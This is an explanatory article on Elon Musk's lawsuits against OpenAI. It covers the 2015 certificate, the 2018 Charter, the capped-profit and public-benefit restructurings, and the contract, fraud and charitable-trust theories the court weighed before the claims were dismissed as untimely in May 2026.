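# Lawsuits over OpenAI's founding charter and nonprofit mission

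## OpenAI's founding documents and the lawsuits over them

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its founders, including Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, promised to develop artificial intelligence for the benefit of the public. Over the next ten years it added a commercial arm and took billions of dollars from Microsoft, and by April 2026 its valuation was approaching $1 trillion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). Musk, who had supplied much of the early money and left the board in 2018, sued in 2024, alleging that Altman and Brockman had abandoned the founding purpose and enriched themselves. In May 2026 a federal court in Oakland, California, dismissed the claims it had tried because Musk had filed them too late. Fortune (2026) reported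 that the jury did not rule on the merits, so the trial did not settle whether OpenAI had violated its mission.

The dispute was mostly about money and corporate form. It bears on AI safety because OpenAI's public promises about safety are part of the same mission, and the suit raised in court whether such a mission is legally binding and who may enforce it.

### The certificate of 2015 and the Charter of 2018

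Jonathan Levy, acting as incorporator, filed OpenAI's certificate of incorporation in Delaware on 8 December 2015. The certificate created the nonprofit corporation and set its legal purpose. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) includes a copy. The nonprofit used this form to register with California's attorney general, who supervises charities on the public's behalf.

The third article, the purpose clause, limits the corporation to charitable and educational purposes within the meaning of section 501(c)(3), the part of the federal tax code that exempts charities from income tax. The corporation's specific purpose is to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology. Under the clause, that technology "will benefit the public", and the corporation "will seek to open source technology ...", open source meaning that anyone may inspect, use and modify the code. The corporation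 "is not organized for the private gain of any person".

The certificate bars private gain outright but qualifies the open-source commitment with "seek to" and "when applicable", and it contains no test for when open source applies. OpenAI was less guarded with the federal tax authority. In 2016 it reported that it would regularly release its research results and share software under open-source licences, though it also intended to keep ownership of its intellectual property, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*.

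The purpose clause does not mention safety. The founders agreed among themselves that "safety should be a first-class requirement", according to *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) by Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge who heard the case. OpenAI also told California's attorney general that it wanted to help the world build safe AI. But neither statement is in the certificate, so any safety duty derived from that document has to come from the words "benefit the public".

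Under the fifth article, everything the corporation owns is "irrevocably dedicated" to the purposes in the third article, and no income or assets may benefit a director, an officer or any other private person. If OpenAI dissolves, whatever remains after its debts must pass to another charity or to a government for public use. Two more articles rule out stock and members, but the bylaws filed with the certificate make the directors members for as long as they serve, with votes on amending the certificate and on disposing of substantially all the assets. Either way, nobody outside the board had a vote, and OpenAI, unlike an ordinary company, had no shareholders who could object if its directors changed course.

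The Charter is separate from the certificate of incorporation, although lawyers sometimes call such a certificate a "corporate charter". OpenAI published the Charter in April 2018 and describes it on its website as "the principles we use to execute on OpenAI's mission". That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and the Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Charter commits OpenAI to sharing benefits broadly, long-term safety (including a promise to stop competing with a safety-minded rival that nears AGI first), technical leadership and cooperation with other institutions. It differs from the certificate on openness, stating that OpenAI expects safety and security concerns to "reduce our traditional publishing in the future".

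State law gives the certificate legal force, and changing it requires a vote and a new filing. The Charter is a web page with no procedure for amendment and no provision on who may enforce it. It says "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", using the legal term for the duty a trustee owes a beneficiary. Musk (2024) therefore relied on the certificate in the *Complaint* that opened his first case, presenting it as a written record of a "Founding Agreement" among himself, Altman and Brockman.

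### From nonprofit to public benefit corporation

In 2017 the founders grew worried that building AGI would cost more than donations could cover. Gonzalez Rogers found that Brockman, Altman and Sutskever appeared to favour a for-profit affiliate. Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, his car company, "as its cash cow". OpenAI says Musk made this proposal in early February 2018 and put the company's chance of success at zero when he chose to leave. He resigned from the board on 20 February 2018.

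The for-profit arm came a year later. In the *Complaint* that opened his federal case, Musk (2024) traced it to a Delaware partnership formed in September 2018 under the name SummerSafe, L.P. OpenAI announced it on 11 March 2019 as OpenAI LP, a capped-profit company in which employees and investors could earn a return up to a set limit and the mission was to come ahead of returns. The nonprofit stayed in control and would receive whatever was left after investors reached the limit. A witness testifying for OpenAI put the total cap "north of $250 billion", so the nonprofit might have had to wait a long time for its share. After creating the partnership, OpenAI moved all its employees and "substantially all" of the nonprofit's intellectual property into it.

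Microsoft then invested three times, on terms that Gonzalez Rogers set out in her order:

| Date | Investment | Limit on Microsoft's return |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion in OpenAI LP | $20 billion |
| March 2021 | $2 billion in OpenAI LP | $12 billion |
| January 2023 | $10 billion in OpenAI Global, LLC, which replaced OpenAI LP as the investment vehicle | $60 billion at first, rising 20 percent a year from January 2025 |

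The limits are twenty times the first investment and six times each of the others. The limit on the 2023 investment grows by 20 percent a year, doubling in about four years, so that investment is only loosely capped. Besides its share of profits, Microsoft gained the exclusive right under the 2019 agreements to supply cloud computing to both the nonprofit and the partnership. It also received a one-year exclusive licence to commercialise one of their models, which could not be open source during that year. It invested a further $750 million in late 2024.

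In October 2025 OpenAI replaced this arrangement with a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit. The original nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all directors of the new operating company, OpenAI Group, and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. On 27 October, the California Attorney General (2025) and OpenAI agreed on conditions for the change.

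### What Musk gave, and when

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. Gonzalez Rogers used the evidence to divide the sum into payments of $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017 and $12.7 million in rent for OpenAI's offices from September 2016 to September 2020. Without the rent, the total is roughly $25 million, or about five quarterly payments, which fits Musk's testimony that he stopped making them after he began to suspect his co-founders in 2017. His last payment, on 14 September 2020, went towards the offices.

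Musk gave all of this money through intermediaries. He first paid YC.org, a charity that accepted money on OpenAI's behalf while the laboratory waited for its tax exemption. Later he used donor-advised funds run by Vanguard and Fidelity. The sponsoring organisation owns the money in such a fund once the donor has paid it in, and the donor can only recommend where it should go.

Other figures for Musk's donations have circulated. At its launch OpenAI announced that Musk had committed to eventually giving as much as $1 billion, and in 2023 Musk wrote on X, his social network, that he had donated $100 million. Michigan Public (2024) reported that his first lawsuit put his gifts at more than $44 million, and McKay (2024), in *Elon Musk Sues OpenAI Again Over Fraud and Breach of Contract*, found the same figure in the second. The judge also wrote of "undisputed $44+ million donations" in the US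 District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). Ten months later she gave the undisputed figure as $38 million, and she did not explain the difference in either order. The lower figure is safer because it rests on exhibits the parties gathered for trial and Musk adopted it under oath. "In strict monetary terms, I contributed $38 million," he told OpenAI's lawyer, according to Bloomberg Government.

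Musk gave just under $10 million of the money after he left the board, all of it for rent. About three quarters of his contributions therefore predate the Charter, so he cannot have made them in reliance on its promises.

### The course of the litigation

Musk sued twice, first in a California state court and then in federal court.

- 29 February 2024: Musk sues Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on five claims, the first of them breach of contract.
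- June 2024: Musk withdraws the state suit.
- 5 August 2024: Musk files a new suit in federal court, with fifteen claims.
- 14 November 2024: Musk expands the federal suit to 26 claims and adds Microsoft as a defendant.
- 4 March 2025: Gonzalez Rogers refuses Musk a preliminary injunction.
- 4 April 2025: Gonzalez Rogers divides the case into two phases.
- 15 January 2026: Gonzalez Rogers refuses OpenAI summary judgment.
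- 27 April 2026: jury selection begins in Oakland.
- 18 May 2026: the jury finds the claims too late, and Gonzalez Rogers dismisses them.

Musk sought a preliminary injunction, a court order that freezes a situation until trial, that would, among other things, stop OpenAI from converting to a for-profit enterprise. Courts grant such an order only if the person asking is likely to win at trial and likely to suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, the balance of hardship tips in that person's favour, and the order serves the public interest. Federal courts in the western states also apply a looser standard, under which serious questions about the merits are enough if the balance of hardship tips sharply towards the person asking and the irreparable harm and public interest requirements are also met. Musk met neither standard. With no injunction to prevent it, OpenAI completed its restructuring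 that October, six months before a jury heard the case.

Along with the refusal, Gonzalez Rogers offered to try the claim about the conversion early, perhaps with the related contract claims, and to put everything else on hold. The US District Court for the Northern District of California did not expect the whole case to be ready for trial until 2027 or 2028. A month later, the case was divided into phases. Phase one covered the claims about the founding: breach of charitable trust, fraud and unjust enrichment against OpenAI and its leaders, and claims that Microsoft had helped them or profited. A charitable trust is property held under a legal duty to use it for a stated charitable purpose, and unjust enrichment means keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else. Phase two covered the claims about competition, mainly antitrust and false advertising, and OpenAI's counterclaims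 against Musk. Only phase-one claims reached the jury in 2026.

A judge may grant summary judgment, a ruling without trial, only when "there is no genuine dispute as to any material fact" and the law entitles the party asking for it to win. The judge must read the evidence in the light most favourable to the other side. In January 2026 OpenAI was the party asking, so Gonzalez Rogers read the record in Musk's favour. She decided that a jury could reasonably side with him on the disputed facts, without deciding whether he was right. Microsoft filed its own motion and won on two of the three claims against it. It went to trial on the third, that it had aided a breach of duty.

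Mekelburg and Burnson (2026), in *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*, reported that Musk gave up his fraud claims on the eve of jury selection, leaving two of the 26 claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The trial had two stages, distinct from the two phases of the lawsuit. A jury would hear the evidence on liability, and the judge alone would then hear argument about remedies.

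The jury was advisory, meaning its verdict guided the judge but did not bind her. Federal judges can use advisory juries for claims that carry no right to a jury trial. After three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors deliberated for about two hours and unanimously found that Musk had sued after the deadline set by the statute of limitations. They therefore did not decide whether Microsoft had aided a breach, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict as the court's own and dismissed the claims the same day, OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California.

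## Whether the founders' promises were a contract or a fraud

Musk first argued that Altman and Brockman had broken a promise to him that he had paid for. He could enforce the promise if it was a contract, or sue for fraud if they had never meant to keep it. Both theories depend on OpenAI's leaders having owed the mission to Musk personally, so a court could rule on either without deciding what OpenAI owes the public.

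### The "Founding Agreement"

In his state complaint of February 2024, Musk alleged that he, Altman and Brockman had made a "Founding Agreement" in 2015 with two terms. The laboratory would be a nonprofit developing AGI for humanity's benefit, not for a company seeking to maximise its shareholders' profits. It would also make its technology open source, weighing only "countervailing safety considerations" against openness, and keep nothing secret for commercial gain. These terms mention safety only as an acceptable reason for withholding technology.

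The complaint said the "Founding Agreement" was "memorialized" in the certificate of incorporation and in "numerous written communications", though no document had that title. The main example was an email of 24 June 2015, in which Altman proposed a laboratory that would build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment". A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Musk replied, "Agree on all." A month earlier, Altman had suggested "some sort of nonprofit" whose staff would get "startup-like compensation if it works".

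These emails support the nonprofit term better than the open-source one. A foundation can own technology without publishing it, and the passages quoted from the June email contain nothing about releasing code. The open-source term therefore rests largely on the certificate, which qualifies it with "seek to" and "when applicable". The certificate is also weak evidence of a bargain with Musk, because OpenAI could change it without him once he had left the board. It did so in April 2020, while he was still paying the rent. According to OpenAI's motion for summary judgment (2025), the amended certificate dropped the open-source clause and committed OpenAI only to "seek to distribute" the technology for the public benefit.

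The complaint alleged that, in return for the founders' promise, Musk gave money, research advice and help with recruiting, including the call that persuaded Sutskever to join. It dated the breach to 2023, when OpenAI released the language model GPT-4, kept its design secret and licensed it to Microsoft. The complaint treated much of OpenAI's earlier conduct as compliant. It said the release of an earlier model, GPT-2, was "contemplated by the Founding Agreement", and that even the for-profit partnership was "initially established to facilitate and fund" the nonprofit's mission.

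In its first court filing, OpenAI denied that there was a contract to breach, saying there was "no founding agreement, or any agreement at all with Musk", according to South China Morning Post's *ChatGPT creator OpenAI slams Elon Musk's claims as 'incoherent'*. On 27 March 2024 OpenAI filed a demurrer, a motion arguing that a complaint fails even if everything in it is true. In it, OpenAI called the agreement "make-believe", Local News Matters reported. Musk withdrew the suit on 11 June, the day before the hearing on the demurrer, so the state court never decided whether the agreement existed.

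When Musk sued again in federal court that August, he listed promissory fraud first among his claims, and breach of express contract had moved down to sixth. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI's lawyers wrote that the "carcass" of the Founding Agreement was now "lowercased and shunted to the back of the complaint". In February, Musk had described leaders who turned on their agreement in 2023, but in the federal case he alleged that they had only pretended to share his concerns while raising money from him. Both accounts could be true, since people sometimes honour a promise for years without having meant to keep it, but the first complaint is awkward evidence for the second.

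### The emails as a contract

California law gave Musk several ways to sue over the same promises. Gonzalez Rogers set out what each required in her May 2025 and January 2026 orders.

| Claim | What Musk had to prove | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Express contract | An agreement stated in words, his own performance, a breach and resulting harm | The judge dismissed it in May 2025 |
| Implied-in-fact contract | The same, except that the parties' conduct shows the agreement | It survived in May 2025; Musk gave it up that October |
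| Fraud, including promissory fraud | A false statement or insincere promise, knowledge that it was false, intent to induce reliance, justifiable reliance and damage | It survived in May 2025 and January 2026; Musk dropped it before trial |
| Constructive fraud | A relationship of trust, conduct or concealment that breached it, reliance and damage | It survived both rulings; Musk dropped it before trial |
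| Unjust enrichment | A benefit that OpenAI received and unjustly kept at his expense | It went to trial |

The judge had already reviewed the emails in March 2025, when Musk asked for a preliminary injunction. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that, beyond the emails, "no contract or gifting document with terms and conditions exists". Many of the exhibits contain only Musk's own words. He congratulated the founders in December 2015, worried in February 2016 about losing to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and explained in April 2016 why no one company or person should control AI. These messages show what Musk thought he was funding, but a contract also needs a commitment from the other side. The only exhibits that contain anything like one are Altman's plan of June 2015, a March 2016 message in which Brockman described the organisation's altruistic aims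 (Musk replied "Sounds good"), and the founders' reassurances of September 2017.

She found the emails "highly suggestive", but there was also evidence that Musk himself had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company. She called his chances of success "a toss-up".

The express contract claim ended two months later. Gonzalez Rogers (2025) noted in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* that both sides agreed no single document was the contract. Musk relied on emails exchanged between 2015 and 2019, but she disagreed that they formed a contract. She did not explain what the emails lacked, but neither the June 2015 plan nor the September 2017 reassurances specified how long OpenAI would remain a nonprofit or what would happen if its leaders changed their minds.

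The implied contract claim survived because it could rest on the parties' conduct. Musk paid every quarter, OpenAI accepted the money and operated as a nonprofit, and the founders reassured him when he threatened to stop paying. But the judge was ruling on a motion to dismiss, which tests only the complaint. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Elon Musk's Case Against OpenAI Can Go Forward, as to Some Claims* (2025) pointed out that whether anyone had breached an implied contract was still to be decided. The post appeared on a law professors' blog, and its author had been local counsel on a brief for former OpenAI employees. A separate claim for breach of the duty of good faith, which the law reads into every contract, failed because it duplicated the implied contract claim.

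Nobody decided whether the founders' promises were a contract or a fraud. The judge required Musk to choose between overlapping claims, and on 9 October 2025 he kept unjust enrichment and gave up the implied contract claim. OpenAI told the court that he had "jettisoned his lead contract claim entirely" because he had no facts to support it, though that is an opponent's account of his motives. At the January 2026 hearing, Musk conceded that his claim against Microsoft for interfering with his contract could not survive without the contract claim.

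### The emails as a fraud

A fraud claim does not need a contract. Under California law, a promise implies an intention to keep it, so someone who promises without that intention has misstated a fact. Lawyers call this promissory fraud. It is hard to prove what the speaker intended at the time, and in October 2024 Fortune wrote that Musk would struggle to do so without clear evidence. Discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, then produced Brockman's private notes from 2017.

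OpenAI says Musk and the others had agreed by that summer that a for-profit was the next step. Musk wanted majority ownership, absolute control and the role of chief executive, and in September he created a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. The others rejected his terms. OpenAI also says he withheld funding during the talks, while the investor Reid Hoffman covered salaries.

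On 20 September Musk emailed his co-founders that this was "the final straw". He told them to either "go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". He said he would provide no more money until they made "a firm commitment to stay", because otherwise he was a fool financing someone else's startup. He ended with "Discussions are over." Altman replied the next day, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman answered through Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk and later joined OpenAI's board. He told her he would "like to continue with the non-profit structure", and Altman told her he was also happy to keep it.

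Brockman was less settled in his private notes, which the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* quotes at length. In September he described the moment as "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He wrote that accepting Musk's terms would destroy both the founders' ability to choose and "the economics".

On 6 November Brockman and Sutskever met Musk and presented ways to raise more charitable money. Brockman noted that they had told Musk they wanted to get more results and raise funds within the nonprofit. But after talking to Sutskever that day, he wrote that "we truly want the b-corp", meaning a benefit corporation. He also wrote "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", and that if they were running a b-corp three months later, "then it was a lie". He wrote that "the true answer" was that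 they wanted Musk out. He could not see them converting without "a very nasty fight", in which "his story will correctly be that we weren't honest with him" about still wanting a for-profit, just without Musk.

In another entry about the meeting, Brockman wrote that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him" by converting without him, which would be "pretty morally bankrupt". Days later, under the heading "our plan", he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions" and that perhaps they should "flip to a for profit". In January 2018 he was still telling Musk that OpenAI would try its best to remain a nonprofit, because its "biggest tool is the moral high ground".

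OpenAI reads the notes differently. In *The truth Elon left out* (2026), published the day after the summary judgment ruling, the company accused Musk of cherry-picking from the journal and pointed to his own remarks in 2017 about moving from a nonprofit to a "B-corp" or a "C-corp", the ordinary form of American company. At trial, Brockman linked the entry about stealing the nonprofit to talk of removing Musk from the board. He and Sutskever had decided against removing him because it felt wrong personally, though right for the mission, according to Elizabeth Lopatto, who reported on the trial.

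This explains part of the entry, but not the words about converting without Musk. The passage about lying is harder to interpret. Brockman may have been reminding himself not to make a promise he might break, and he did write that he did not want to say they were committed. Yet he had already reassured Musk in September, and he expected Musk to be right in calling them dishonest. The dates help OpenAI somewhat, because fraud depends on what the speaker intended when he spoke, and the most damaging entries come more than six weeks after the September emails. The September notes quoted in the order show ambition and a wish to be free of Musk, but not a settled plan to convert.

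OpenAI's main legal argument was that the September messages were, at best, "expressions of present feeling" that showed enthusiasm for a structure but did not promise to keep it. The company cited a federal appeals ruling that promises too vague to enforce as a contract cannot support a fraud claim either. It also argued that Musk had not believed the messages. He had testified that he began to suspect in 2017 that he was being "swindled", and OpenAI said he had stopped his main funding in August, a month before he received them.

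Gonzalez Rogers decided in January 2026 that a jury should hear the fraud claims. The statements concerned a factual matter, the existence and maintenance of the nonprofit structure, and she thought Brockman's notes "could be read to suggest" that he meant to deceive. Musk's suspicions in 2017 did not prove he knew he could not trust his co-founders. They had worked to reassure him, he testified that he agreed to keep funding OpenAI once he understood that its basic mission would continue, and he gave millions of dollars afterwards. The constructive fraud claim required a relationship of trust, and it survived because the charitable trust claim, which also survived, supplied one. She also left the jury to decide whether Musk had sued in time.

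Even a complete win on the September 2017 emails would have covered only part of Musk's money. The reassurances in them could not have induced payments he had already made, and most of what he paid afterward was rent. Judge Gonzalez Rogers treated the timing as a matter of damages or time limits, not as a reason to dismiss the claim. To recover the earlier donations as fraud losses, Musk would have had to show that the founders were already insincere in 2015 or 2016, but the notes quoted in her order begin in September 2017. Early in the case, she had dismissed the claim that Microsoft aided the fraud, because its alleged help began in July 2019, after the last of the promises.

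The jury never ruled on fraud. According to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*, Musk asked to drop both fraud claims shortly before jury selection, saying this would "streamline" the case, and the judge agreed. Musk then no longer had to prove that he had believed the September reassurances, and his own testimony would have made that harder to prove.

### Unjust enrichment

Unjust enrichment was the only one of these theories to reach the jury. California courts treat it as quasi-contract, under which the recipient of a benefit must return it as if there had been an agreement, typically because the benefit came through mistake, fraud, coercion or request. Musk had stopped pleading the promise as a contract, but his unjust enrichment claim still relied on it. He argued that OpenAI had broken an implied understanding with him.

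OpenAI objected that a donor expects nothing back, and that "an expectation of adherence to conditions is not an expectation of compensation." Its closest authority was *Coleman v. Frontier Mission Fellowship*, an unpublished 2023 California appeal decision. The plaintiff said he had donated his services on condition that a university keep a campus permanently. The court refused to treat the condition as grounds for a quasi-contract claim, and said it knew of no authority for recovering conditional donations to a nonprofit through such a claim.

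Gonzalez Rogers answered that only a plaintiff suing over services must have expected payment, and that Musk's claim did not concern services. Her order does not discuss *Coleman*, whose remark about conditional donations seems to apply to gifts of money too. The objection therefore still had some force when the case went to trial, but the verdict on timing made it unnecessary to resolve.

### One donor's bargain

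Even if Musk had proved everything he alleged, a contract would have protected only the terms he could show he had agreed with his co-founders, which were nonprofit status and, less certainly, open source. It would not have covered the Charter's safety promises. According to Musk, Altman sent him a draft of the Charter in April 2018 and asked for comments, but by then Musk had left the board and given most of his money. The usual remedy for fraud is compensation for what the victim lost, and for unjust enrichment it is the return of what the defendant gained. In his state complaint, Musk had also sought an order compelling OpenAI to follow the Founding Agreement, but no contract claim survived to support one.

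Musk's $38 million was less than 30 percent of the roughly $133.2 million in charitable contributions that OpenAI reported from 2016 to 2020. The other donors were not parties to his emails. They also had no say when he withdrew the state suit, gave up the implied contract claim or dropped the fraud claims, because a private claim belongs to the person who brings it.

Musk also sued under California's false advertising law, relying partly on the announcement that launched OpenAI in December 2015. Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the claim because Musk had agreed to fund the project in June 2015, before the announcement, and had helped write it. Someone who had no part in writing the announcement still couldn't sue just for having believed OpenAI's promises, because the law is open only to people who lost money or property through the false statement.

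## Whether Musk's donations created a charitable trust

A donor can create a charitable trust by giving money for a particular charitable purpose, which binds the recipient to that purpose even if the donor gets nothing in return. Musk could therefore win on this claim even if he fails to prove a "Founding Agreement". The claim could also lead to a broader remedy than unjust enrichment, because someone who holds property on trust has to keep using it for its purpose, not just repay what the donor gave.

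### Trusts, gifts and conditions

Under California law, a charitable trust requires property, a charitable purpose, and a settlor (the person who creates the trust by giving the property) who shows an intention to create it. The *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* takes this test from *City of Palm Springs v. Living Desert Reserve*, a 1999 California appeal decision. Nobody disputed that Musk's donations were charitable, since the law treats promoting research as a charitable purpose. The parties disagreed about whether he had given the money for a specific purpose and whether he had shown that he meant to.

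Most gifts to charities do not create trusts. A cheque sent to a charity without further instructions is an outright gift, presumed to be for the charity's general purposes. The charity's board decides how to spend the money within those purposes, and may later amend them. Katz (2005) asked whether a board that applies earlier general gifts to amended purposes wrongs the donors or acts responsibly by keeping the charity useful. OpenAI's board made such an amendment in April 2020, when it dropped the open-source clause from the certificate of incorporation.

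A donor can limit this freedom by giving money for a narrower purpose. If the terms of a gift direct a charitable corporation to use it for "a particular one of its purposes", the corporation has a legal duty to do so, according to CALI's *Supervision/Enforcement of Charitable Trusts*, a law textbook chapter.

A gift that reverts on breach is harsher, because the charity loses the property if it breaks the donor's condition. California courts read a gift this way only if the document expressly provides for forfeiture, and otherwise they prefer to find a trust. Musk had no such document and told the court that he had kept no right to get the money back, so he needed to show that his donations created a trust.

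Lawyers also use the word "trust" more loosely. In its motion for summary judgment, OpenAI cited a 1953 California decision under which all the assets of a purely charitable corporation are "impressed with a charitable trust" because of the purposes in its articles. So OpenAI did not dispute that its certificate limited how it could use donations, but it argued that Musk's gifts had added no further limit and that he could not sue over the limits that applied to all donations.

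### The hospital example

Both sides took the distinction between general and specific purposes from the Restatement (Third) of Trusts, a summary of American trust law that courts often follow. Under one of its comments, a gift to a charitable institution for its general purposes does not create a trust, but a gift "for a specific purpose, such as to support medical research" does.

Suppose a donor gives a hospital $1 million. If she doesn't say how to use it, the hospital can spend the money on nurses, beds or a new roof, and there is no trust. If she gives it "to support medical research", the hospital holds it on trust and cannot spend it on the roof. This is true even if the hospital already does research, because her instruction removes a choice its managers would otherwise have had.

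The hospital example is harder to apply to OpenAI because AI was its only line of work. Restricting a donation to "AI research" would have ruled out almost nothing, so such a donation looks more like a gift to the hospital generally. The terms Musk alleged would have ruled out more. The certificate let OpenAI decide when open source applied, and a donor who insisted on open source would have removed that discretion. But Musk would have needed evidence beyond the certificate, which did not contain so strict a term.

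OpenAI argued that to create a charitable trust, a donor has to attach restrictions particular to his own gift, not just repeat the organisation's mission. Gonzalez Rogers found no support for this in the case law. Medical research is "intertwined in the fabric" of a research hospital, she wrote, yet a gift to support that research creates a trust. She thought the same was true of Musk's alleged condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and open-source organisation.

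The comparison is inexact because the hospital has complied with an instruction to spend money on research once it has paid the researchers, while a condition that the recipient remain a nonprofit could bind the institution long after the money is gone. OpenAI was a nonprofit laboratory when it received Musk's quarterly payments. According to Law360, the defendants argued at trial that OpenAI had spent his donations years before he sued. For the trust to matter after the money was spent, it would have to cover what the donations had helped to build, including the intellectual property that OpenAI moved into its for-profit partnership.

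The judge used a narrower example when she instructed the jury in May 2026. According to Piedmont Exedra's *In the hands of humans* (2026), she described a specific purpose as "a gift to a hospital to support medical research on a particular disease". A gift for the hospital's general use would not count. Medical research as such, which had been specific enough in January, now fell somewhere between these two examples. Musk needed a purpose as specific as research on a particular disease, and open source was the closest he had.

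### Musk's argument and OpenAI's objections

Musk counted his time, advice and reputation as property he had given OpenAI, along with $38 million. "Without me, it would not exist," he testified, according to Bloomberg Government. OpenAI answered that a trust can hold only property, and that knowledge, skill and labour are not property. It also argued that the cash belonged to Musk's intermediaries by the time it reached OpenAI, so they would be the settlors of any trust. Gonzalez Rogers ruled that giving through intermediaries did not stop Musk from suing.

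Musk also gave OpenAI some Tesla cars and named four employees who should have them, the plainest instructions he attached to any of his gifts. OpenAI gave the cars to those four as bonuses, so he had no grounds for complaint about them.

On the question of intention, Musk said that he had given the money on the understanding that OpenAI would keep to its founding aims, and he offered emails as evidence. OpenAI replied that no gift document existed. On 30 April 2026 Musk acknowledged in court that no contract had set the terms of his donation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026). He said he had relied on his understanding of the mission and had reviewed the certificate. "If you make a nonprofit, it's a nonprofit," he said. "What more do you need to know?" This testimony helped OpenAI, because someone who gives in reliance on a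 charity's certificate seems to be giving for the charity's general purposes, as set out in the certificate.

OpenAI's tax filings and audited financial statements reported no restricted gifts of this kind. The federal tax authority defines a donor's restriction as one that limits a gift to a use more specific than the broad limits in the organisation's articles. OpenAI said that Musk had access to the filings and never objected. In closing arguments, its lawyer Sarah Eddy called Musk "the witness whom no document and no other witness corroborates", according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026).

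The lack of a formal document did not defeat Musk's claim by itself, but it made his claim much weaker than the donor's in *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation*, the 2005 California case on which he and the judge relied. That donor paid for a professorship in cardiothoracic surgery to support basic science research, and the terms of the gift named another medical school that would receive the money if UCLA did not meet them. Musk's wishes had to be inferred from evidence such as congratulatory emails.

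Musk then had to show that his donations had a specific purpose. OpenAI objected that every restriction his lawyers could identify was already in the certificate, the Charter or another public document, and that all donors give subject to such commitments. It cited *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware decision under which the founder of a charitable corporation gives "outright to the corporation to be used for its corporate purposes". Musk's lawyers argued that the rule about general-purpose gifts applies only to donations from the public, not to those from a founder like Musk. Gonzalez Rogers called this argument "novel, and unsupported" but did not rule on it.

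Finally, Musk had to show that nonprofit status was one of his terms. OpenAI answered that he had considered a for-profit OpenAI himself. His 2017 proposals could not cancel a trust that already existed, since a settlor who has given property away for good cannot usually change its purpose later. But they are evidence of what he had meant a year earlier, because his readiness to give up nonprofit status on terms that suited him suggests that he had not thought of it as permanent.

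At trial Musk testified that he had supported a for-profit entity but objected to letting it overshadow the nonprofit, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). This fits his conduct in 2017 better than an absolute ban on for-profit entities would, but it also makes the trust's term harder to apply. A trust that allowed a commercial arm would need a limit on that arm's size or powers, and none of the emails the judge listed in March 2025 contains one.

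Musk also argued that OpenAI's own requests for money had created a trust, a theory that depended less on his own words. MLex's *Musk, OpenAI file trial briefs on key charitable trust dispute* (2026) reported that both sides filed briefs in April 2026 on a California statute about charitable solicitations. Musk's theory was that a charity that asks for money for a declared purpose must use it for that purpose. OpenAI answered that the theory had "no legal or factual basis". It had argued earlier that the statute covers appeals to the public, not requests to an organisation's own members, and Musk had been a member until he left the board.

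Courts do not always hold charities to their fundraising appeals. Brody (2004) cited a federal appeals court decision about the March of Dimes, an American health charity. Applying North Carolina law, the court refused to limit the donated funds to the purpose for which the campaign had solicited them.

### Why the judge called it a "toss-up"

When Musk asked for a preliminary injunction, he relied on emails and social media posts to show that his donations had depended on OpenAI remaining a nonprofit. The US District Court for the Northern District of California listed eight items in its March 2025 order. Such messages are better evidence of a trust than of a contract because a trust depends on what the settlor intended, so even messages containing only Musk's words could help him. But they had to show that he was attaching a term to his money, not just describing his hopes for it.

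| Date | Message | Value as evidence of a trust |
|---|---|---|
| June 2015 | Altman proposes a nonprofit "for the good of the world", and Musk agrees | Shows a shared plan before Musk gave any money, but no condition |
| December 2015 | Musk congratulates the founders and writes that "we have right on our side" | Shows a moral aim, but no terms |
| February 2016 | Musk worries about DeepMind and approves "whatever it takes" to hire the best people | Concerns hiring and leaves OpenAI free to choose its methods |
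| March 2016 | Brockman describes OpenAI's altruistic aims, and Musk replies "Sounds good" | Shows that Musk approved of the aims while he was a donor |
| April 2016 | Musk calls for caution and for wide distribution of AI's power, adding "That is why we created OpenAI" | His fullest statement of purpose, though it does not mention nonprofit status |
| August 2017 | Musk hears of a new structure that Altman and Brockman want and replies, "Please encourage them to go start a company" | Suggests that he wanted any company kept separate from OpenAI |
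| September 2017 | Musk refuses to give more unless his co-founders commit to the nonprofit, and Altman says he remains enthusiastic | The clearest condition, but it came after most of the money |
| 2023 and 2024 | Musk complains on X that OpenAI has betrayed its nonprofit aims | Weak evidence of what he intended when he gave, since his last payment was in 2020 |

Gonzalez Rogers rejected OpenAI's argument that there was no evidence its leaders had solicited Musk's donations subject to these commitments, because the emails contained reassurances. But she thought it "debatable" whether the messages were enough to create a contract or a trust, since there was no gift document and there were signs that Musk had considered a for-profit himself, so she called his chances a "toss-up".

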